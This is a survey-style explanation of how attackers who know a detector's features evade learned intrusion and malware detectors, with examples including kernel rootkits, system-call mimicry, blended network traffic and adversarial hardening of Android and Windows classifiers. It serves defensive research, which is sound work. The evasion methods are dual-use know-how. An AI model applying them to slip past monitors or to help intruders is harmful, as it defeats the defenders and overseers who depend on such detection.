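# Evasion of learned intrusion and malware detectors by attackers who know the features, with direct kernel object manipulation as the main case

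## Learned detectors and what an informed attacker knows

Intrusion detection is the monitoring of a computer or network for signs that someone has broken in or is trying to. The draft *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls software that automates this work an intrusion detection system and the notice it sends to an administrator an alert. Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a program is malicious. Defenders use learned detectors for both tasks. These programs separate malicious from normal activity using a rule fitted to example data, while older tools relied on rules that experts wrote by hand.

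A learned detector works from measurements called features, such as the size of a file or the number of network connections a program opens. Nothing outside these features can affect its result. An informed attacker, one who knows which features the detector uses, can therefore keep the measurements in the normal range, do the harm somewhere the features do not cover, or falsify the data from which the detector computes them. Falsifying the data usually requires control of the operating system.

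### The kernel, and what runs above and below it

The kernel is the most privileged part of an operating system. It allocates memory and processor time and manages devices such as disks and network cards. A process is a running program together with the memory the kernel has allocated to it. An ordinary process cannot directly access the hardware or another process's memory. To open a file or send data, it makes a system call, a request for the kernel to do it. The processor enforces this division by running ordinary programs in a restricted mode and kernel code in an unrestricted one. Code with kernel privilege can read or change nearly everything in memory, including the memory of any security software on the machine.

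The kernel also keeps records of which processes exist, which files they have open and much else, and a tool that lists the running processes gets its list from these records. A rootkit is malicious software that hides an intruder's presence. Some rootkits divert the system's own function calls through the attacker's code (hooking), while others change the kernel's records directly, a method called direct kernel object manipulation. In both cases, a detector that relies on the compromised kernel for its data may be computing correct features from false inputs. An intruder normally needs administrator-level access before installing a kernel rootkit, so the rootkit helps the intruder stay in a system they have already entered.

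A hypervisor is software that runs beneath an operating system and can inspect or restrict it. Cloud companies use hypervisors to run many customers' systems on one machine. Monitoring software at this level is useful to defenders because it sits outside the kernel, where a rootkit cannot easily reach it.

### From a trace to an alarm

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) describes a detector simple enough to follow by hand. It works on traces, which are lists of the system calls a process makes, in order. In training, the detector slides a window along traces of normal activity and records which calls follow each call one place later, two places later and so on. It stores these pairs in a database of normal behaviour. To check a new trace, it slides the same window along the trace and counts the pairs that are not in the database.

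Their worked example has a trace of eight calls and a window that looks three places ahead, which gives 18 pairs. Replacing the fourth call, a request to map memory, with a request to open a file produces four pairs that are absent from the normal trace, so the score is 4/18, or 22%. The replacement changes six pairs, but two of the altered pairs occur elsewhere in the normal trace and so count as normal.

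For a real test, Forrest and colleagues chose sendmail, a Unix program that delivers mail. A set of 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but the database had only about 1,500 entries. Normal runs of other programs, checked against sendmail's database, scored roughly 5% to 32%. A working system needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm, but Forrest and colleagues did not set one.

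Most learned detectors have the same two parts, a feature extraction method and a classifier. In the notation of *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020), the feature extraction method φ turns a file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z), and the classifier f turns x into a label, 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. Usually f computes a score and compares it with a fixed threshold. The feature space is the set of possible values of x, and the problem space is the set of real files or actions from which φ computes them.

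The step φ discards information. If two programs produce the same x, f gives them the same label, however different they are. Forrest and colleagues left out the parameters of each call, the timing, and everything a process does between calls, so opening a harmless file and opening a sensitive one count as the same event. In *Mind the Gap*, Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020) state that when the features lack the information needed to tell malicious from benign, the resulting error is statistically irreducible. A better model on the same features does not remove it.

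### Signatures, classifiers and models of normal activity

Signature matching, the oldest kind of detection, involves no learning. It compares files or traffic with patterns taken from known attacks. It rarely raises a false alarm over an attack it has a pattern for, but *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that it fails entirely against new variants.

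A classifier learns from examples of both malicious and normal activity. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides training data from more than 3.2 million files that people had submitted to VirusTotal, which scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. For Windows programs, the features are 2,568 numbers that describe properties such as the file's size, byte statistics, text strings and header fields. This is static analysis, which examines a file without running it, whereas dynamic analysis runs the program and records what it does, such as the system calls it makes. The training files come from the first 52 weeks of collection and the test files from the next 12, so a classifier has to handle malware newer than any it learned from.

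Such a classifier is meant to learn what malicious programs have in common, so that it catches ones that no signature covers. Smith and colleagues argue that many learned detectors in effect learn signatures instead, partly because researchers choose training samples on which several signature-based products already agree. Some of this criticism applies to EMBER2024, where a file counts as malicious when at least five unrelated products flag it. However, Joyce and colleagues added a separate, harder test set of 6,315 malicious files that every product missed at first. This set can only contain evasive files that the products eventually caught.

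An anomaly detector, such as the system-call detector, trains only on normal activity and flags whatever departs from it. It can therefore flag an attack that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag harmless changes, such as a software update or a new employee. It may miss an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and behaves like the account's owner, a limitation that Forrest and colleagues acknowledged.

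### Why the threshold cannot be very strict

Two rates describe how well a detector performs. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious events that set off an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of normal events that do. With a stricter threshold, smaller departures from normal set off an alarm, so both rates increase. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, so choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the curve.

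A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds excellent. On a system with a million events a day it means about 1,000 false alarms a day. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the consequences for a small site with a million audit records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. What the security officer wants to know is the probability that an alarm is real. With I for an intrusion and A for an alarm, Bayes' theorem gives

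P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]

Here P(I) is 20 in a million. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector that catches all 20 malicious records also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. If the false positive rate falls to one in 100,000, there are about 10 false alarms and two thirds of all alarms are real. Cutting detection from 100% to 70% at that rate lowers the share of real alarms only to 58%. The false positive rate matters more than the detection rate because normal records far outnumber malicious ones, and ignoring that imbalance is the base-rate fallacy.

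Axelsson had to guess at the numbers, but later measurements are no more encouraging. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, examined 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. A security team of nine faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% had any link to a successful attack. About 49% were correct matches with an innocent explanation and at least 27% were failed attacks, so most of the alerts were not strictly errors. The network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. This is one site with an unusually open network, and the figures leave out alerts from software on individual machines, but the burden is common. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe analysts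 who cope by suppressing whole classes of alert or skimming by severity, which creates blind spots that a capable attacker can use.

Designers therefore tend to fix a tolerable false positive rate and accept whatever detection rate comes with it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the original EMBER classifier detected more than 92.99% of malware at a false positive rate below 0.1%. This practice helps the attacker, because an attack can look somewhat abnormal and still score below the threshold, which the defender has raised to limit false alarms.

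### Levels of attacker knowledge

How hard it is to get below the threshold depends on what the attacker knows. In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov divide a detector into its features, its training data, and its classification algorithm with the fitted parameters. An attacker who knows only the features can gather samples, train a substitute detector on them and test evasions against it. A mimicry attack, which makes the malicious file resemble known benign ones, is simpler. An attacker who also knows the training data can build a substitute closer to the original. An attacker who knows all three parts can rebuild the detector, test against it privately, and send the target only a version that passes.

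An attacker at the other extreme has only the detector's outputs. NIST (2025) calls this a black-box attack, a full-knowledge attack white-box, and everything in between gray-box. Definitions of gray-box vary. Li and Li's grey-box attacker knows the training data, the feature extraction method and the learning algorithm, but not the fitted parameters or the defences. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on machine-learning systems, defines a graybox attacker as one who knows the model's architecture and training configuration, and treats access to data separately. A success rate against "grey-box" attackers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

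*SoK* also classifies attackers by how many queries they can make: none, one, some fixed number, or no limit. Malware that arrives on a victim's machine may get only one try, while an attacker with a private copy of the detector can test against it without limit. Probing a live system is riskier because the defender may notice.

An experiment by Šrndić and Laskov gives a rough idea of how much each level of knowledge helps an attacker. They modified 100 malicious files that had originally scored almost 100% on PDFrate, a public online service that rated PDF files for maliciousness. Knowing only the features, they lowered the median score to about 33%, even though they could freely alter just a sixth of the features and increase another sixth. When they also knew the classifier's type and its training data, the median fell to about 28%, so knowledge of the features accounted for most of the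 drop.

Defenders may struggle to keep a detector's features secret. PDFrate's creators had not published a full list, but their technical report described 135 of the 202 features, and one of the training sets was available to researchers. EMBER's feature format and extraction code are public and have become a standard in malware research, and two of the people behind EMBER2024 work at the security companies CrowdStrike and Cisco. EMBER therefore gives an attacker a very good first guess at the features a commercial product uses, though this does not prove that any product uses the same ones. NIST lists knowledge of the feature representation among the common assumptions about gray-box attackers and singles out cybersecurity as a field where it matters.

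Keeping the features secret may still make evasion harder. Šrndić and Laskov did not test attackers with little knowledge of the features, because they knew of no technique for that case at the time. But a defender who relies on secrecy has no good way to find out when the features have leaked.

The same reasoning applies to knowledge of the defences. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. *SoK* points out that security researchers assume attackers have such knowledge and would call one without it "naïve"; only machine learning needed a special name for the informed case. NIST describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and it says new defences should be tested against strong adaptive attacks. PDFrate is an early example. Its creators had proposed adding a small amount of anticipated attack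 data to the training set. Šrndić and Laskov confirmed that this worked against the anticipated attack, but detection accuracy fell below 10% when they used a different one.

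## How an attack can stay within what a detector has learned to accept

An informed attacker begins with a program or action z that does the intended harm but would set off an alarm. The attacker wants a substitute z′ that does the same harm and that the detector labels benign. Write H(z) for the set of all programs or actions with the same harmful effect as z. With φ as the feature extraction method and f as the classifier, the attacker needs a member of the evading set

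E(z) = { z′ in H(z) : f(φ(z′)) = 0 }

If this set is empty, no amount of skill helps. If it has members, the attacker still has to find one.

A hypothetical detector with two features shows how few changes an attacker may need. It counts the suspicious operations in a program (a) and the items that are common in harmless programs (b), computes the score 3a − 2b, and raises an alarm at 4 or more. The weight on b is negative because the benign training examples contained more of these items than the malicious ones did. A malicious program with a = 2 and b = 0 scores 6 and sets off the alarm. If the attacker adds two of the b items, the score falls to 2 and there is no alarm, although the harmful part of the program is unchanged.

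One added item would leave the score at 4, which still raises an alarm, and a program with a = 10 would need 14 added items. But an attacker who can keep adding items can always add enough to avoid the alarm. If the detector instead recorded only whether any such items were present, b could never exceed 1, and a program that needs both suspicious operations could never score below 4.

### Imitation, blind spots and false records

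Adding harmless items is a form of imitation, since it moves the measured values into the normal range. An attacker can also act where no feature records anything, or falsify the records. The notation so far does not distinguish these methods because it omits the record. For a detector of running programs, a monitor, often the kernel, makes a record r(z), and the detector computes φ(r(z)) without handling z itself.

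An attacker who imitates changes the activity itself until an accurate record of it gives normal feature values. An attacker who uses a blind spot does harm that the record r or the features φ leave out, so the values are normal without any disguise. An attacker who falsifies replaces the true record r(z′) with a false one, r′, so φ(r′) can look normal whatever the activity z′ is.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, gave examples of attacks that a detector watching system calls would miss. A compromised web browser could hide every headline that mentions one political party, and a compromised mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in every third message from a company's chief executive. Neither attack needs an unusual system call, and Wagner and Soto saw little that such a detector could do about them. They also thought such attacks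 could do only limited harm to the rest of the machine, because a program normally needs system calls to reach anything outside its own memory.

These detectors, like the one Forrest and colleagues built, also ignored call parameters, which gave an intruder a more useful gap. The attacker can wait until the program is about to open some file, then substitute a sensitive one. Wagner and Soto knew of only one system-call detector that examined parameters, and it covered only a small class of them. They described the substitution as apparently another form of mimicry. It also exploits a blind spot, because the attacker imitates the normal order of calls but does the harm through a parameter that the trace omits.

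In Wagner and Soto's attacks, every call in the trace really happened, and the kernel reported it correctly. Once a rootkit makes the kernel's reports wrong, better training of f does not help a detector that has no other source of data.

### Mimicry of system-call sequences

Wagner and Dean sketched the idea of a mimicry attack in 2001, and Wagner and Soto developed it into a method that defenders can use to test a detector. They targeted one version of the detectors based on the work of Forrest and colleagues, which checks every six consecutive system calls in a trace against a database of normal sequences.

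They made three assumptions about the attacker. The attacker knows the algorithm, because the design of a widely used product cannot stay secret for long. The attacker can also predict most of the normal database, since the same software on the same operating system should behave much the same everywhere. The third assumption is that the attacker can take control of a running program without setting off an alarm. This is plausible because a common way of seizing a program, by exploiting an error in how it handles memory, changes what the program does next without itself making a system call, so the detector can only catch what the intruder does afterwards.

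Let A be the set of traces that the detector accepts and M the set of traces that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack is possible if and only if A and M overlap, and the overlap is the evading set E(z) for this kind of detector. Wagner and Soto showed that a program can check for this overlap. Whether the detector accepts the next call depends only on the previous five, so a finite automaton can represent the detector. Such an automaton reads the trace one call at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A second automaton represents M by accepting any trace that contains the harmful calls in the right order, with any number of ineffective calls between them. Standard methods combine the two automata and search for a trace that both accept, in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

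The ineffective calls give the attacker most of the freedom. Almost any system call can serve as one, because a call with an invalid parameter fails without effect but still appears in the trace. None of the detectors Wagner and Soto knew of checked whether a call had succeeded.

They tried the method on pH, a system that descends from Forrest's and slows a program down as unusual calls accumulate. They trained it for two days on a file-transfer server handling hundreds of large downloads, and confirmed that it detected a publicly available attack on that server. Their first search for a disguised version of the attack failed because three of the attack's calls were unreachable through the normal database, so padding could not make the trace acceptable.

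They then changed the attack by hand. The original opened an interactive session for the intruder, which required two of the three missing calls. The new version instead made one fixed change that would let the intruder return later with full privileges, and it avoided the third call by using something already on the server. This time the search found an acceptable trace of more than 130 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. The trace produced no mismatches, so a stricter alarm threshold would not have caught it. Each search took less than a second, and the whole exercise took a few hours once the software was written.

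The failed first search shows that the normal database did constrain the intruder, who had to give up the interactive session. The constraint was not enough, however, because the intruder could still achieve another harmful goal. H(z) is therefore narrow only to the extent that the attacker insists on one particular effect.

The experiment has other limits, most of which Wagner and Soto listed themselves. They checked the disguised attack's trace against the database they had already collected, using stide, a related detector that accepts fewer traces than pH. They never ran the attack against a machine protected by pH. They tested one attack on one server program under one configuration, and did not measure how well an outsider could predict the database. Tan, Killourhy and Maxion independently reached similar conclusions in the same year by different methods, which makes the general finding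 more credible, but neither group measured how often such attacks succeed in practice.

Wagner and Soto advised designers to record parameters and error codes and to keep the normal database as small and precise as possible. In the formal problem, each measure shrinks A. A smaller A also excludes more legitimate behaviour that training missed, which causes more false alarms.

### Blending into network traffic

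Network detectors face a similar problem. Many attacks arrive in packets that carry instructions for the target machine to run. Attackers learned to encode these instructions differently in every copy, so that no fixed signature matches them. These polymorphic attacks still tend to look unlike normal traffic, so an anomaly detector can flag them. *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, introduced a version that also resembles normal traffic.

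The attack's main target was PAYL, a detector that learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets. A variant, 2-gram PAYL, does the same for adjacent pairs of bytes. The attacker collects some normal traffic, estimates the same frequencies and chooses an encoding key that makes the attack's bytes match them. The packets must also carry the key and a small decoder so that the victim machine can recover the attack's instructions. The attacker fills any remaining space with normal-looking data.

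Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, asked how hard it is to find the key. They represented the detector as a finite automaton and proved that, given the automaton and the attack's instructions, finding a key such that the automaton accepts the key followed by the encoded instructions is an NP-complete problem. A proposed answer to such a problem is quick to check, but no known algorithm finds an answer in polynomial time in every case. The theorem covers two simple encodings. One replaces each byte value with another according to a table, and the other combines the instructions with a repeating key by exclusive-or. Fogla and Lee stated the result for the second encoding but omitted the proof for lack of space.

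The proof for the substitution table starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions, each on three true-or-false variables, and solving it means choosing values that satisfy every condition. Fogla and Lee turned each variable into a byte value in the attack that the table can replace in two ways, one for true and one for false. They turned each condition into a section of the automaton that accepts only the replacements satisfying it. A suitable key then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding keys would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

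This is consistent with Wagner and Soto's polynomial-time search because the two problems differ in one respect. An intruder padding a system-call trace can choose each ineffective call separately, but an attacker building a substitution table must replace a byte value the same way wherever it occurs. A replacement that helps at one point in the message may cause a mismatch at another, so the search has to settle all of them together.

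NP-completeness gives the defender little protection because it concerns the worst case. The proof uses artificial detectors built to encode logic puzzles, whereas a real detector encodes the patterns of ordinary traffic. The attacker also needs only a key that scores below the threshold, not the best possible one. Fogla and Lee pointed out that allowing a fixed proportion of errors does not make the worst case easy. It does help a great deal in the cases an attacker meets in practice.

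Their experiments support this. For 1-gram PAYL, which uses single-byte frequencies, they expressed the search as an integer programming problem and gave it to a commercial solver. The solver took 6.5 seconds on average on a 2 GHz laptop processor and came within 0.2% of the best possible answer. For 2-gram PAYL they used hill climbing, which starts from a random key and repeatedly makes the single change that helps most. It took about ten minutes to run 25,000 steps with the substitution table and a little over an hour with exclusive-or. An attacker can run these searches in advance, where the defender can't see them.

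PAYL still limited these attacks. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, an attack using substitution had to be spread over at least two packets of 730 bytes to evade the 1-gram version, and at least three to evade the 2-gram version. Shorter packets left less room for padding, and at 418 bytes the attacker needed eight to evade the 1-gram version. Exclusive-or encoding matched normal traffic much less well than substitution did. The exploit and the decoder also have to fit the profile reasonably well, since the key does not disguise them. If they exceed the threshold by themselves, no key will let the attack evade PAYL.

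Fogla and Lee also proposed using such attacks to improve the detector. Some byte transitions add a lot to the anomaly scores of normal packets but little to those of blended attacks. Leaving these transitions out of the score would allow a stricter threshold at almost the same false positive rate. They described this as a plan and did not report testing it.

### From feature values back to a working program

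The attacks described so far alter real traces and packets. Much of the later research instead altered the list of feature values x directly, looking for a change δ such that the detector accepts x + δ. Researchers call this a feature-space attack, and it is easier to carry out because it only involves changing numbers. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022) object in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* that an attacker can't run a feature vector and needs a real program with those values, which may not exist.

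For software, φ usually has no inverse, because several programs can share the same x and some values of x belong to no program. It is usually not differentiable either, so the attacker cannot calculate how a slight change in the program would shift the score, the way one can for a pixel's brightness in an image. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* that changing a single byte can break a program.

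Adding features is also usually easier than removing them. Many Android malware detectors record each feature as 1 if a program contains some component and 0 if it does not. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that changing a 0 to a 1 means adding the corresponding code or permission, which usually leaves the malware working, while changing a 1 to a 0 may mean removing something the malware depends on. In the toy example, the attacker could easily increase b but could not reduce a without giving up part of the attack.

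Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four constraints on a realistic attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the change with the transformations available, for example by adding code but not removing it.
- The changed program must keep the behaviour that matters to the attacker. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so in practice researchers run tests on both.
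- The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The change must survive ordinary processing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of code that can never run.

The last two constraints are easy to neglect. Pierazzi and colleagues point to an earlier attack that only added entries to the list of permissions and components an Android app declares. The malware still worked, but a simple check for unused permissions could undo the attack. Another attack left traces in the modified app that lightweight tools could find without any learning. Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, replace robustness to preprocessing with absent artifacts, a constraint that covers such traces.

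Meeting the constraints changes features that the attacker did not mean to change. To add one call from a benign app, the attacker may also have to add the code that prepares its parameters and the libraries it relies on. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η. The real program then has the features

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

and the attacker usually cannot calculate η in advance. It can raise or lower the score, and adding the same piece of code to two different programs can produce two different values of η.

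The toy detector shows how this affects an attack. Suppose that every two harmless items require supporting code with one more suspicious operation. Adding two items to the original program then gives a = 3 and b = 2, for a score of 5. Four items lower the score to 4, which still raises an alarm, and six lower it to 3, which does not. If each item required its own suspicious operation, every addition would raise the score by 1 and padding would never work. A feature-space analysis that ignored side effects would predict success with two items in both cases.

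Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists that respects the limits on realistic feature changes. A defender can therefore show that no real program obtained by the permitted changes gets below the threshold by showing that no permitted δ does. This holds only if the limits are right. A defender who wrongly assumes that attackers cannot alter some feature may prove the detector safe only against attacks that leave that feature unchanged.

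The other theorem gives a sufficient condition. A real attack exists if a feature-space attack exists and the attacker can produce every permitted feature change exactly, without breaking any constraint. This condition roughly holds for images, where an attacker can set each pixel independently, but rarely for software. Attackers who modify software therefore search by trial and error or use the detector's scores as an approximate guide. They can also aim for a score well below the threshold to leave room for side effects.

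These difficulties make evasion harder but not rare. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies working pieces of benign Android apps into malware. It took only minutes per app on average to evade both a standard detector and one hardened against evasion. The gap between the two spaces can also hurt the defender. Berger and colleagues found that classifiers retrained on feature-space attacks could do far worse against real modified apps than classifiers retrained on such apps, with a difference of up to 96%.

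### What the Phantomware proof rules out

Rullo (2026) proved in *Phantomware* that no algorithm can guarantee a successful evasion for every combination of malware and detector. Rullo was concerned with defenders, who sometimes generate evasive variants of known malware to train detectors on them. The proof shows that defenders cannot count on obtaining even one such variant.

A detector may correctly label every working variant of a malware sample as malicious, in which case no algorithm can find one that evades it. Rullo adds that even when evading variants exist, an attack can need arbitrarily many attempts to find one, so no fixed limit on attempts is enough for every sample, detector and attack.

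The first step alone proves the theorem, and it requires very little of the detector. A detector that labels every file malicious has an empty evading set, but nobody could use it. The theorem could therefore hold even if attackers can evade every detector that has a tolerable false positive rate. To reassure a defender, a proof would have to show that the evading set is empty for a particular, usable detector and for the malware it is likely to encounter, which Rullo did not set out to do.

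If a working, undetected variant exists, an attacker who can list all the variants and test each one will eventually find it. No number of attempts set in advance is enough for every case, but that does not make any particular case difficult. The lack of a fixed limit matters most when the attacker has few attempts, such as when each one risks alerting the defender.

The proof also assumes that the attacker starts from one fixed piece of malware. Attackers can start again with a different program or settle for a different kind of harm, as Wagner and Soto did after their first search found nothing. Rullo gives the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Instead of encrypting the files directly, it might inject code into another process to do so. A search limited to superficial rewrites of the original program would not find this version.

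Finally, the proof assumes that the detector examines the variant itself. If an attacker can falsify the detector's records so that they look normal, the original malware can go undetected even when the evading set is empty.

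## Malware classifiers: measured evasion and adversarial training

Most evasion experiments start with malware that a classifier already detects. Researchers alter each sample in ways that should leave its behaviour intact, then measure the attack success rate, which is the share of samples the classifier now labels benign. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender generates evasive samples, labels them malicious and trains the classifier on them. Published attack success rates after such training range from zero to over 90%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the limits researchers set on the attacker.

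### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier to make few errors on the training examples as they are. Adversarial training adjusts it to make few errors after an attacker has changed each example in the most damaging way available. McFadden and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, which in the notation used so far is

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L( f(x′; θ), y ) ]

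x holds the feature values of a training example, and y is its correct label. Δ(x) is the set of feature values that the attacker can reach from x while keeping the malware working. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's output is for the altered example x′, so the inner maximum is the loss from the attacker's best change against the current classifier. E is the average of this loss over the training data. The defender chooses θ, the classifier's adjustable parameters, to minimize that average.

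Suppose an attacker can produce three versions of a malicious file, the first unaltered, with losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 2.3. Ordinary training uses only the first, whose loss is already low, so the model changes little. Adversarial training uses the third because it has the highest loss. If that lowers the third version's loss to 0.2 but raises the second's to 1.5, the second becomes the worst case, and the defender has to run the attack and retrain again.

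Researchers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for real software because the set of possible changes is too large to search, so they use whatever an attack finds in limited time. A low attack success rate after training may therefore mean either that no evading change is left in Δ(x) or only that the test attack missed it. The training offers no assurance about changes outside Δ(x).

In 2020, Li and Li trained Android malware classifiers on the worst result from several attacks and tested them against 26 attacks. The training made the classifiers resist many more attacks, but attacks that imitated benign apps or combined several methods still succeeded. Accuracy on benign apps also fell.

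### REPLICANT: a learned attack, used for hardening

Earlier attacks on Android classifiers mostly searched for evasive changes from scratch for each piece of malware. REPLICANT, built by McFadden and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to train a program by trial and error. The program receives a large reward for evasion and a small penalty for each change and each failed query. It learns a policy, a rule for deciding from a sample's current features whether to change it further or submit it to the target classifier. The same policy works on malware it was not trained on.

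The permitted changes all add self-contained pieces of code from benign apps, as in the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The malware's own code stays in place, so it should still behave as before. McFadden and colleagues excluded pieces that would conflict with one another, calculated in advance how each piece would change the features, and ran the experiments on the resulting feature values. Their success rates did not come from running altered apps, so they depend on the additions working as assumed.

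The REPLICANT attack was tested against seven classifiers, each with three feature sets. The attacker saw only the labels the target returned, could query it 20 times per sample, and practised on a substitute classifier trained on different data. When the substitute shared the target's design and features, REPLICANT evaded detection for 96.6% of samples after an average of 3.6 queries. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, including badly matched ones, it succeeded 78.8% of the time. Three earlier attacks succeeded 57% to 65% of the time under the same conditions.

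A version that picked its actions at random reached 59.4%, so much of the success evidently came from the available changes themselves. The learned policy added about 19 percentage points.

The test set contained only malware that every classifier had detected before alteration, which was a minority of recent malware. Classifiers trained on samples from 2021 missed 63.8% of unaltered malware from 2022 and 95% of that from 2024, so an attacker with a new sample often would not have needed to alter it. For these figures, a file counted as malicious if at least two VirusTotal products flagged it. With a threshold of four products, the classifiers missed 46.9% of the 2022 malware, and REPLICANT's overall success rate rose to 94.1%.

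To harden the classifier, McFadden and colleagues used a white-box version of their attack with unlimited access to the classifier's scores. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new policy against the current classifier, collected every evasive sample the policy produced during training, and retrained the classifier on those samples. Before hardening, white-box policies evaded the classifiers 99.9% of the time, averaged over three years of test data. After hardening, they succeeded on 9.9% of samples.

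They also tested the hardened classifiers against an attack not used in the training, the greedy method of Pierazzi and colleagues, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. It succeeded 16.3% of the time overall, but 51.2% of the time against one of the seven classifiers. Hardening the classifiers with the greedy method instead was much less effective. REPLICANT still evaded them 62.4% of the time, probably because the greedy method keeps choosing the same few pieces of code and so produces less varied training samples.

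These were strong tests because the attacker had full access to the hardened classifiers, but the attacker chose from the same pieces of code that the defender had used. McFadden and colleagues therefore repeated the hardening with only half the pieces. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, and one with the full set succeeded 91.3%. The classifiers had learned to resist particular additions, and little of that resistance carried over to others of the same kind. A real attacker can collect code from any benign app, so the higher figure seems the better guide to what a defender should expect.

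Hardening also lowered the classifiers' average performance on unaltered apps at first. McFadden and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware found. A perfect score is 100. Mean F1 in the first month of testing fell from 80.4 to 74.8, with one classifier losing about 18 points and another gaining slightly. Averaged over three years, the hardened classifiers scored slightly higher than the originals, 29.5 against 26.7, but both scores are too low for a usable detector.

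Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps raised the three-year average F1 to 49.8 but did almost nothing against the white-box attack, which still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Adding a round of hardening to each update kept F1 at 49.0 and cut the attack's success rate to 0.6%. That rate may understate the threat, because the attacker used a fixed policy and did not retrain it as the classifier changed. Against hardened classifiers without updates, fixed policies succeeded only 0.1% of the time, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test with direct access. The two tests covered different periods, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much testing with a non-adaptive attack overstates a defence's effectiveness.

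### Hardening until the attack finds nothing

Two other studies alternated attacks and retraining until evasion almost disappeared. The earlier one, *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024), hardened a model from the pipeline of a commercial antivirus product. The model classifies reports of what a program did in an isolated test environment. The reinforcement-learning attacker knew everything about the model and could add or replace certain entries in a report, such as file names. Its success rate fell from about 100% to about 0% within several rounds.

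The attacker edited the reports rather than the malware. Producing and running an altered program for every attempt would have taken about seven years on the researchers' equipment, compared with 45 hours for editing reports. The researchers checked by hand that the edits were consistent with a program that still worked, and described how an attacker could produce such programs. They argue that this shortcut favours defenders, who need only realistic feature values for training, while an attacker needs a working program. The argument holds as long as the edits match what real programs can do. Berger and colleagues' results show how badly training can go with unrealistic edits.

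Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also proved that if the best possible policy for a given set of changes evades the model with probability 1 − p, the model is robust to those changes with probability p. This is close to a definition, and its practical value depends on finding the best policy, which reinforcement learning may fail to do. Their set of changes also excludes removing entries and rewriting source code, although the attackers they consider include malware authors, who have the source. They took their malware from three families of related samples, which they chose because these act maliciously even without a network connection.

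Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) report similarly strong results in the newer study, *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. They treat the contest as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the defender's problem contains the attacker's, and in practice alternate between the two. An existing attack tool, MAB-Malware, alters the training malware until it evades the current classifier, and the defender then retrains on all the evasive samples found so far. The tool adds benign content, edits parts of the file that should not affect how it runs, and replaces some code with equivalent code. Jurečková and colleagues assumed these changes would not break the malware and reported no test runs of the altered files.

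The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It used the 2018 version of the EMBER features and was trained and tested separately on each of three families of Windows malware. The attacker had full access to the classifier. The table gives the share of test malware that evaded detection.

| Malware family | Original classifier | After one round of retraining | After repeated rounds |
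|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round of adversarial training was nearly enough to stop evasion for Mokes, but it had almost no effect for DCRat. The tool produced a full batch of 155 evasive DCRat samples three times in a row before the accumulated training data stopped it. For Strab, the few remaining evasions took an average of 3,118 queries, up from 31 originally.

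The final attack was adaptive only in that Jurečková and colleagues reran the tool on the final classifier. They did not try another tool or let the attacker use changes held back from training. In the REPLICANT experiments, held-back pieces of benign code were enough to undo the hardening. Jurečková and colleagues interpret their result as an approximate equilibrium in which the attacker has run out of options, but the training record for Strab gives some reason for doubt. The number of new evasive samples fell from 128 to 118 to 25, then rose to 99 before falling to 1, so the drop to 25 did not mean that the attack was nearly exhausted.

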